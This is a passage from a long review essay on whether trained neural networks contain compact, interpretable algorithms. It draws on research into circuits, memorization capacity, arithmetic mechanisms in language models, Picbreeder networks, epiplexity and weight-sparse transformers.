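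The same edge detectors help a network recognize wheels, faces and buildings, and this reuse can save many weights. Suppose each of a thousand categories depends on 20 parts, and detecting a part takes 500 weights. Separate detectors for every category would take 10 million weights. A shared set of a thousand detectors takes 500,000, plus 20,000 to connect them to the categories, which is about 19 times fewer. But a thousand parts are still a lot for anyone to understand, so finding reuse is weaker evidence that networks contain compact algorithms than finding a short algorithm would be.

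Researchers have since found circuits in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions two well-known examples. The first involves *induction heads*, which continue a repeated passage. One component marks each word with the word before it, so in a text that mentions "Harlan Voss", "Voss" is marked "Harlan". When "Harlan" comes up again, a later component finds the word marked "Harlan" and copies it. This works even for names that never appeared in training, which wouldn't be possible with a table of known names. The second circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It picks out the names, detects that John appears twice, and suppresses that name, which leaves Mary. Arithmetic in large language models looks less tidy (see "The view that trained networks are as complicated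 as what they model").

Furman also gives a theoretical reason to expect composition. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but for arbitrary functions the number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For photographs with a million pixels, it would exceed the number of atoms in the universe. Real networks need far fewer, so the functions they learn must have some special structure, which Furman thinks is composition. Networks can reproduce any modest arrangement of logic gates without growing too large, and mathematicians have found many functions, mostly ones built up step by step, that deep networks can represent with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. He admits that this doesn't prove his view, because some other kind of structure might also explain the success.

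### Search as a compressed list of responses

Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that if training favours short procedures, it would favour systems that search for good actions, which is an especially powerful kind of procedure. Some tasks need a different response in each of a huge number of situations. A system could store all the responses, or it could store a way of working them out, which may be much shorter.

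In a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits, a list of the best exit for every combination of starting point and destination has 999,000 entries of 2 bits each, or about 2 million bits. A map needs 10 bits to record where each of the 4,000 exits leads, or 40,000 bits. If a program that searches the map for the shortest route takes 5,000 bits, the map and the program together are about 44 times shorter than the list. When a road closes, the map also needs just one or two corrections, while thousands of entries in the list may be wrong.

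The argument is sound, but it compares search only with a list. Compactness favours search only when the task has no shorter direct rule. If the streets form a regular grid, a rule such as "go east or west until you reach the right column, then north or south" is shorter than either and involves no search. Modular addition also has a direct rule, a trigonometric formula that the network uses to compute the scores for 113 possible answers. The network does then choose the highest-scoring answer, but so does any classifier with 113 categories.

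Search also takes time. The route finder may have to examine hundreds of junctions before it gives an answer, but a network has a fixed number of layers for each output. A shallow network may therefore be unable to run the shortest program, although a model that writes out its reasoning has more steps available. A preference for small weights, or for functions that random weights often produce, also need not favour the shortest program. The argument makes internal search plausible in large systems that face varied tasks, but it doesn't show that training usually produces it. The section "What simplicity arguments say about a trained system's goals" discusses what such a system would search for.

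### How far the examples reach

Furman calls his case studies an existence proof and accepts that they might be unusual. Researchers can very rarely give a clean and complete account of a network, and in real language models their tools typically explain only a small part of the model. He also concedes that weight decay drives the switch in modular addition, and that it's unclear how far this explanation extends to other settings.

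The choice of examples biases the evidence in two ways. Modular addition has a one-line program, so finding a compact algorithm in a network trained on it is little evidence about what networks do with tasks that have no short solution. Researchers are also much more likely to understand a mechanism if it is simple. If half the mechanisms in a network were compact and half involved thousands of small interacting effects, nearly all the published circuits would come from the compact half. Barez and colleagues describe a wide gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, so networks could contain a great many complex mechanisms that no one has identified.

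Furman answers that a network can look disorganized and still contain a program. He borrows a thought experiment about neuroscientists who study the chip in an old games console by measuring and disabling single transistors. The chip is certainly running a program, but the neuroscientists would find transistors that help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound, and might decide that the chip had no clear organization. Furman thinks that the other networks contain programs just as the readable ones do, and that the readable ones are exceptions because their design or training forced the program into a readable form.

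This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the mess that there is no program. But it also means that unreadable networks, which are the great majority, are not evidence for the hypothesis. A hidden program might also be enormous. The software on a games chip is much simpler than the chip's transistor activity, but modern software can run to millions of lines.

A deeper difficulty is saying what counts as a program inside a network. You can change one network's weights into another's in tiny steps, and the behaviour changes smoothly throughout. If the first network contains a subroutine that the second lacks, there is no obvious step at which it disappears. Furman considers this problem unsolved and hopes that singular learning theory will help.

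In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that performance on new data depends only on the function a network computes. A complete lookup table for modular addition and the circle algorithm give identical answers, so they generalize equally well. The reader suggested that Furman's evidence was about simple functions rather than simple mechanisms. Furman replied that gradient descent acts on a particular set of weights, and two sets that compute the same function can respond quite differently to further training. That seems correct and explains why the mechanism could affect the outcome, but it doesn't establish that training is more likely to produce the simpler mechanism.

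Another reader pointed out that gradient descent can miss a compact solution. The reader recalled a study in which a network had to solve several easy image problems and report whether an odd number of the answers were "yes". The network failed to learn the task once there were around four problems, but it could handle up to 20 when training also rewarded the intermediate answers. Furman agreed that the gap between ideal and actual learning is large. He added that pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce output that looks random, must be impossible for any practical training method to learn, since learning them would break modern cryptography.

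A reader with a doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs, was surprised that anyone found the hypothesis controversial. This reader expected neural networks to be about as modular as living things, with many recognizable parts but also many odd connections between them. The reader also expected networks to learn fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. The networks that add on circles fit that description rather well, since they spread a short formula over hundreds of redundant units.

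## The view that trained networks are as complicated as what they model

People who expect trained networks to be complicated inside argue that a network has to store every fact and exception it gets right, and that a preference for simplicity can't change this. A network that learns modular addition can be simple because the task has a one-line program, but much of what a language model learns has no short program. Some proponents also claim that networks use many partial rules even for tasks that a short algorithm would solve. The argument about facts follows from the definition of description length, while the claim about partial rules has to be tested by examining networks.

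### A floor under the complexity of the weights

Anyone who has a network's weights, and code that can run networks of that design, can reproduce its output for every input. The code and the weights together are therefore a program for the function f that the network computes, which puts a limit on the function's Kolmogorov complexity:

K(f) ≤ K(weights) + c,

where c is the length of the code. Suppose the code takes 100,000 bits and the shortest program for the function takes a billion. The weights then take at least 999.9 million bits to describe, even with the best possible compression. The training method makes no difference to this floor.

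A simplicity bias can still lead a network to a simpler function. With few examples, a network may learn that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and get "brought" wrong. But once it gets the exceptions right, its weights must contain them in some form.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result about the size of the weights, which weight decay keeps small. It covers transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision. For a very complex function f, the lowest possible total size of the weights, in units of the smallest nonzero weight allowed, is close to K(f) / log₂ K(f). If K(f) is a billion bits, that is about 33 million. Weight decay can't push the total any lower without changing what the network computes. The theorem also gives some support to the view that networks have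 compact internals, because it implies that the network with the smallest weights is nearly as compact as the shortest program. But Musat doesn't show that training finds this network.

Real networks may be far more complex than they need to be. Measuring *complexity* from a weight file is also misleading. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* points out that weights contain a lot of random information left over from their starting values and from training. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how complicated they are inside ("Whether a simple function needs a simple mechanism").

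### Facts that no rule can supply

The floor matters only if the function is complex, and for language it almost certainly is. No rule of English determines that the capital of Texas is Austin, or when a particular museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to specify, even given that it falls between 1500 and 2025. A model that can recall the founding years of a million institutions therefore contains about 9 million bits of information about them, and better reasoning wouldn't reduce that number.

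Li tested language models on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity, including questions about founding years and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Letting a model reason at length before it answered added only about 2 points.

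Newer models didn't know noticeably more than older ones of the same size. By contrast, one estimate that Li cites has the number of parameters needed for a given level of reasoning ability halving about every three and a half months. If facts could be compressed at that rate, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

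Some of this pattern may come from the test. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours larger models. Li also counted refusals as ignorance, which could hide some progress if newer models refuse more often. Still, even a cleverly designed model probably has to store facts that it can't infer from others.

### How many bits a network can store

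Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers can store by training them on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it took 11 bits to specify a token and 704 to specify a sequence.

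After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the same sequences using the network's predictions. The number of bits saved is the amount the network has memorized. For example, if a sequence takes 704 bits to encode without the network and 4 bits with it, the network has memorized 700 bits of information about that sequence.

As the datasets grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 complete sequences. Because random sequences have no shorter description, these 25 million bits are a direct example of the floor. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the bits in a weight file don't hold any of the data.

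The figure depends on the task and the training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts such as a country's capital. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got about 0.78. The last column of the table applies each rate to a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Work | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of the larger model |
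|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 29 billion bits |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Facts | 2 | 16 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 6 billion bits |

Even the lowest figure is far larger than the few thousand bits a program for modular addition might take. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters, is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes if the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter still applies at that size. But these figures measure capacity, not how much of it a model trained on ordinary text fills with facts.

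The capacity is also tiny compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorized more than a small part of the text and must rely mostly on patterns that many texts share. When the researchers trained networks on real text, performance on new text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the networks' capacity. They suggest that a network that can't store every example separately has to share information between examples. Limited capacity may therefore lead networks to learn general rules, even though they use much of that capacity to store particulars.

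### Partial rules for arithmetic

The floor argument doesn't apply to ordinary addition, which has a very short program. A network could learn that program, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a set of rules that each cover only some cases.

Researchers gave the language model Llama3-8B problems such as 226 − 68. To find the units that mattered, they replaced a unit's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, accounted for most of the model's performance. One of these units was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers, to results with a certain remainder, or to patterns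 of digits. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the important units to at least one such rule.

Several imprecise rules can together produce a precise answer. Suppose the model has three rules, which favour answers from 150 to 180, answers ending in 8, and answers with a 5 in the tens place. The range leaves 31 candidates, the last digit cuts these to 158, 168 and 178, and the tens digit leaves only 158.

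When the researchers switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model made mistakes because the matching units didn't favour the right answer strongly enough, not because it had too few rules. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching units on average.

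They also examined checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. The partial rules accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance from the earliest stage at which it was good at arithmetic, and training kept adding to them. In small networks trained on modular addition, by contrast, a general algorithm replaces memorization. The Pythia result suggests that training can settle on a long solution to a problem that has a short one.

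There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose which kinds of rule to look for, which they acknowledge may impose human categories on the model. The models also process a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard for them to add numbers digit by digit as people do.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also splits addition into parts. They built a substitute for much of the network out of components that are easier to interpret, then checked their conclusions by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described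 carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The model also combines methods on tasks other than arithmetic. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identifies Texas and then Austin, but it also uses a more direct method. The shortest program would use only one of these methods.

### Partial rules that work together

A rule that looks wasteful in one sum may be efficient if the model also uses it elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal began around 1960, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before its first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed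 from 1995 to 1998.

The best evidence for reuse comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February, instead of moving round a circle of 12 months as one might guess. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

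They traced the addition largely to 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of the units in one layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other units in that layer cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 units form groups that each represent the sum on a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the circle with period 2 indicates an even number, and the circle with period 10 indicates a number ending in 2. The circle with period 20 narrows this to 2, 22, 42, 62 or 82, and the larger circles favour numbers near 22.

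On this account, a unit that responds to even sums is part of a number system rather than an isolated trick. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit as several parallel computations that are ambiguous individually but together point clearly to one answer. This largely reconciles the partial rules with an earlier rival account, because units that look like a collection of rough rules when examined singly can be seen as an algorithm when considered together. That earlier account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), had argued that three language models add by combining positions on a helix, much as small networks combine angles on circles.

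Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also found that three Llama models reused many of the same units whether a problem appeared in symbols, in words or as computer code. When a model solved a problem in code but failed on the same problem in symbols, copying the activity of about 50 shared units per layer from the successful attempt corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. This may overstate the reuse, because some of those units are in layers where the answer is already present, so the copying may simply have carried the answer across. On average, only 31 per cent of the units matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats.

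The 2026 results revise the "bag of heuristics" view more than they refute it. The compact account covers addition in a single model, and Feucht and colleagues don't explain how that model turns a sum of 14 into February. That step seems less reliable than the addition, since on questions about months that the model got wrong, its internal state still contained the correct sum in 63 per cent of tests. None of these works gives a comparably compact account of multiplication or division, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important units for each operation were unique to it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) still describes the mechanisms of arithmetic as debated, and offers another account in which the model represents carrying as a continuous quantity and then rounds it.

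### The argument from complex systems

In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers shouldn't expect short mechanistic explanations of large networks. They compare networks to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly. Meteorologists forecast rain by studying pressure and temperature rather than tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should likewise study patterns of activity across many units instead of single units and circuits.

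They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, they reason, people should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same. Any explanation that short will also leave out rare cases, where simple rules fail. Those cases account for much of a model's size and are often the source of the risks.

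They also cite past attempts to explain parts of networks. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one mechanism in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of units that seemed to perform a task, but the group worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different set of sentences.

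The floor argument supports part of this view. If a model's function takes billions of bits to describe, a kilobyte of text can't reproduce it. But an explanation of a mechanism doesn't have to reproduce everything the mechanism stores. One sentence can explain how to find a number in a telephone directory with a million entries. That sentence also lets us predict what will happen if someone changes an entry, even though it contains none of the numbers.

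The objection that a simple explanation would allow a much smaller model is also weaker than it looks, because models have become much smaller for a given level of reasoning ability, according to the estimate that Li cites. Only factual knowledge has been hard to compress, as we would expect if large models combine fairly compact skills with many stored facts. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an accurate account of the general rule may still fail to predict what a model does in the unusual situation that someone is worried about.

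### Large but regular, or irregular throughout

Two networks can each contain a billion bits of complexity but be organized very differently. One might have a million bits of general machinery and 999 million bits of facts, all stored in a similar way. Another might have a million separate mechanisms of a thousand bits each, with nothing in common. Both have the same total complexity and the same lower bound on it, but a person could hope to understand the first network's machinery, while the second would require a million separate investigations.

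Measurements of storage can't tell these networks apart, but other tests could.

| Test | If the network is large but regular | If it is irregular throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Explain randomly chosen behaviours one after another | Each needs fewer new parts than the last | Each keeps needing new parts |
| Change a part found on one task | The effects on other tasks are predictable | The effects vary from task to task |
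| Replace parts with short descriptions of them | Accuracy holds up, even on rare cases | Accuracy falls, especially on rare cases |

Tests that change one part of a network have produced the most encouraging results so far. Feucht and colleagues identified directions in the network's activity using only plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the change very strong, which suggests that other parts of the network also matter. Facts can show the same regularity. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin, so it seems to look up both capitals in much the same way. The Chinchilla result points in the other direction.

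As with the published circuits, however, none of these researchers chose behaviours at random. A network could use shared parts for arithmetic and state capitals but many unrelated special cases to judge tone or recognize a joke. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rest may involve irregular mechanisms, or regular ones that the method misses. For example, the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't reveal regularities in how the model produces them.

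## Whether a simple function needs a simple mechanism

A network can compute a simple function in a needlessly complicated way. Suppose we start with any network that computes a simple function and add two identical copies of a second network, whose million weights were set by coin tosses. We add one copy's output to the first network's output and subtract the other's. The two contributions cancel for every input, so the function is unchanged. But at 16 bits per weight, the combined network's weights take 16 million more bits to describe. A function's complexity therefore sets only a lower bound on the complexity of the weights that compute it.

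Nobody expects training to produce this particular network, but the example shows that we can't infer simple internals from a simple function alone. We also need the premise that training tends to find the simpler of the mechanisms that compute the same function. Most of the evidence for simplicity bias doesn't support that premise. When Mingard and colleagues measured how often random weights produce a function, they counted every weight setting that computes it, however messy the mechanism. A simple function could be common because a huge number of messy mechanisms compute it.

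Observing a network's outputs can't show whether a simple function needs a simple mechanism either. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can match in every observation made so far and still respond differently to the same intervention. Researchers therefore have to find two networks with the same outputs, look inside both, and change their parts.

### One skull, two networks

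*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) did this with networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Colouring each pixel according to how active a unit inside the network is there produces a picture of everything that unit does. This is impossible for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

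The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and an algorithm made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated those favourites, sometimes adding units or connections. The site had no target picture, and one line of descent happened to produce a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues made the second network by first rearranging the evolved one into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels, the two networks produced pictures that looked the same, but their internals looked different.

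| | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | Appears early and persists through the layers | Appears only in the final output |
| Individual units | Separate units for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth | Irregular patchwork, much of it unlike a skull |
| Effect of changing one weight | Often a recognizable change, such as a wider mouth or a wink | A meaningless distortion |

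The evolved network draws the skull with only 24 distinct patterns of activity, so a compact mechanism for this picture exists. The network trained by gradient descent had an architecture that could hold that mechanism, but it learned a much messier one. Kumar and colleagues call the learned mechanism "fractured", because it handles the two sides of the skull separately when one mechanism could serve both, and "entangled", because changing one part affects features that should be independent.

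The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight only swings the stem from side to side. Networks made entirely of ReLU units were also messy when trained by gradient descent.

An orderly mechanism could be hidden if each of its parts were spread over many units, so the researchers also looked for order in combinations of units. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly this way, but far less so than the evolved one. Changing groups of weights in random directions still distorted the trained network's picture, while the evolved network's picture stayed symmetric.

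Gradient descent may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm evolved networks to match a fixed picture, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they resembled a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. A network optimized directly to match the skull can reduce its error by fitting each side separately.

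### Small networks with nothing left to predict

The networks are tiny and draw three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues accept that this is a toy domain. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures that they liked and could develop further, which favoured networks that vary in ways people find meaningful, while nothing in the second network's training rewarded that.

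A bigger limitation is that the training set contained every pixel. In modular addition, the network had to answer pairs it had never seen, which required a general rule rather than a table of training answers. The skull network was never tested on unseen pixels, so a tidy mechanism would not improve its score. Kumar and colleagues also don't mention using weight decay, and the addition networks never generalized without it or some other regularization. The skull experiment therefore lacks both of the pressures that seem to produce compact mechanisms. It shows that a network can fit a simple target with messy internals, but not how often this happens when those pressures are present.

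Kumar and colleagues allow that more data might unify mechanisms that start out fractured. GPT-3 could correctly add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the total wrong when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They point out that one can't tell from GPT-4's correct answers whether a single mechanism for adding had replaced several, or whether the separate ones had just become more accurate. Feucht and colleagues looked inside one model and found that it uses the same units to add months, hours and plain numbers, which suggests that some unification does occur.

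Three works from 2026 followed up the picture experiments. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce fairly orderly internals if the network has the right shape. They repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units showed clear left-right symmetry. Three standard methods of cutting a network to the same size produced nothing similar, so having few weights was not enough. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks with more or fewer were less orderly. The effect disappeared when a single network had to draw three pictures, which is a discouraging sign for finding it in models that do thousands of things.

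Do and colleagues also argue that orderly solutions become rarer as networks get wider. By their formula, for a target built from three parts and a network with three layers, at most about 7 in 10,000 solutions are orderly when each layer has 10 units, and at most about one in a million when each has 100. The formula is rough, because it counts possible wirings and treats the counts as volumes. Simple functions take up a large share of the weight settings, but if their conclusion is right, most of the settings in that share compute those functions through messy mechanisms.

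In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original skull experiment, added a second network that compresses the main network's activity through a very narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it. They penalized the main network for whatever the second one couldn't reconstruct. With this penalty, gradient descent drew the butterfly using much more symmetric units. The method failed from some random starting points, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

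They then tried the penalty on division modulo 97, which is closely related to modular addition. With weight decay alone, the typical network needed 98,000 training steps before it could answer unseen problems. The most effective version of the penalty cut this to 8,000, though each step took more computation. Here the orderly mechanism is useful for the task, and rewarding order helped the network generalize sooner.

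The third work, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can judge images. The resulting skull network was less fractured internally than those produced by gradient descent, but no unit or weight corresponded neatly to the mouth or the eyes. These results support the idea that the route to a solution affects the mechanism, and suggest that human taste helped make the original networks tidy.

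### Short programs that take too long

In the skull experiment, a compact mechanism was available, but training did not find it. In other cases, a compact mechanism exists but takes longer to run than the network allows.

The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that finds the best move. It tries every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works backwards from the results. Perfect chess is therefore a simple function by Kolmogorov complexity. But if each position has about 30 legal moves, looking ahead three moves for each side means examining 729 million positions, and looking ahead 40 for each side means examining about 10^118, more than any computer could. A network with a fixed amount of computation for each move needs a different method, such as storing many patterns that tend to mark good and bad positions. That mechanism may be far longer than the exhaustive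 search program.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its weights hold megabytes of information about the game. But a short program containing the rules, the training procedure and the random seed would reproduce those weights if run for thousands of hours on specialized chips. The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, so a measure of how much the network has learned has to take computing time into account.

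The proposed measure is a version of MDL. Fix a time limit T, and consider only programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within that limit and can also generate datasets with those probabilities. Among them, choose the program P with the smallest total of

length of P + expected bits needed to encode the data using P.

The first term, for the chosen program, is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can use, and the entropy is what still looks random to them. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time.

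The main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The researchers trained networks to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What the cells do | Structure learned (epiplexity) | Remaining randomness |
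|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeat a regular pattern | Little | Little |
| 30 | Look random | Almost none | Close to the maximum |
| 54 | Form complex but partly predictable patterns | A lot | Moderate |

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of work to apply, but a network with limited time can learn completely different things from each.

In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter total code, and their own description length grew as computing power increased. The researchers attribute this growth to the networks learning a long list of approximate shortcuts about shapes that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better,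 and the description length fell sharply. They had probably learned to apply the eight-bit rule 48 times.

So the best mechanism for a single function can get shorter as the learner gets more computing power. The researchers think this is unusual, and that with natural data more computing power will generally reveal more structure. Their account of what the networks learned is also partly inferred from code lengths.

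Modular addition was a favourable case because the trigonometric formula is both short and quick enough for a one-layer network to compute. We should expect a compact mechanism when the shortest program for a function is also fast, but if that program is slow, a network that has to produce its output immediately will probably have a long mechanism even though the function is simple.

The direction of a task also matters. The same researchers trained networks on one set of chess games, recorded in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the game could have reached it. The second format had higher epiplexity once the networks had enough computing power. After further training, the networks that had used it were also better at judging which side was ahead,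 though no better at chess puzzles.

### Simple for a person or simple for a network

Description length depends on the language, and a person studying a network uses a different language from the network's. Suppose a language model with 100 billion parameters encodes new text at 2.9 bits per token. Someone writes a 300-kilobyte manual, about as long as a short book, that explains enough of the model's workings for a reader who follows it to predict text at 3.6 bits per token. We can then measure how simple the model is for people by how much of its performance a readable explanation of a given length recovers.

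The manual's length, 2.4 million bits, means little until we compare it with the size of the smallest network that also reaches 3.6 bits per token. If that network takes a billion bits, the manual is about 400 times shorter, and people have a very efficient language for describing what the model does. If it takes a million bits, the model's methods are easier to express in weights than in words.

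A feature can be easier to describe in words than to store in a network, or the reverse. A manual can use the word "sarcasm" without defining it, because readers know what it means, while a network has to store whatever it uses to recognize sarcasm. A network may also rely on a feature that people have no word for and would need pages to describe. The circles in modular addition are somewhere in between, since they are easy to explain to anyone who remembers some trigonometry, but few people would have guessed that a network would add that way.

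The measure also produces a curve rather than a single number. The first few pages of the manual might recover most of the performance, while the last small improvement might take vastly more pages because it depends on rare facts and exceptions. People who agree on every measurement could therefore still disagree about whether the model is simple, if some care about typical behaviour and others about unusual cases. Nobody has come close to writing such a manual for a large language model, so opinions about its length rest mostly on prior expectations and experience with small parts of models.

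Readability can also conflict with brevity. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for the mouth. The picture needs only one mouth in one position, so drawing it doesn't require one. People find the evolved network easy to understand partly because it has such controls.

### Training for simple internals

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce readable mechanisms, developers can try to change the training so that it does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network, according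 to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part held at its average activity. Among models with equal overall performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary, or dense, ones. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

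One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and nine connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

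Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than following the obvious rule of counting the brackets still open. This explanation implies that a long list should cause mistakes, because the extra text dilutes the average. When tested, the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation is short, readable and good at predicting errors, but the simple mechanism it describes only usually gives the same answer as the simple function the programmer had in mind.

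*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of that computation should be avoidable, since many neurons end up doing nothing, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

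Such a model doesn't necessarily have a short description, either. Just recording which million of a billion possible weights are nonzero takes about 11 million bits. The model is readable because each part interacts with few others.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers, presents this work as part of the field's progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. The work is good evidence that readable mechanisms can handle some language tasks, but its implications for ordinary models are mixed. Forcing weights to zero made the circuits 16 times smaller, which suggests that dense training does not already produce compact ones. But part of that difference may come from the measurement, which counts connections between single neurons and channels, so a simple mechanism spread thinly over many neurons looks large.

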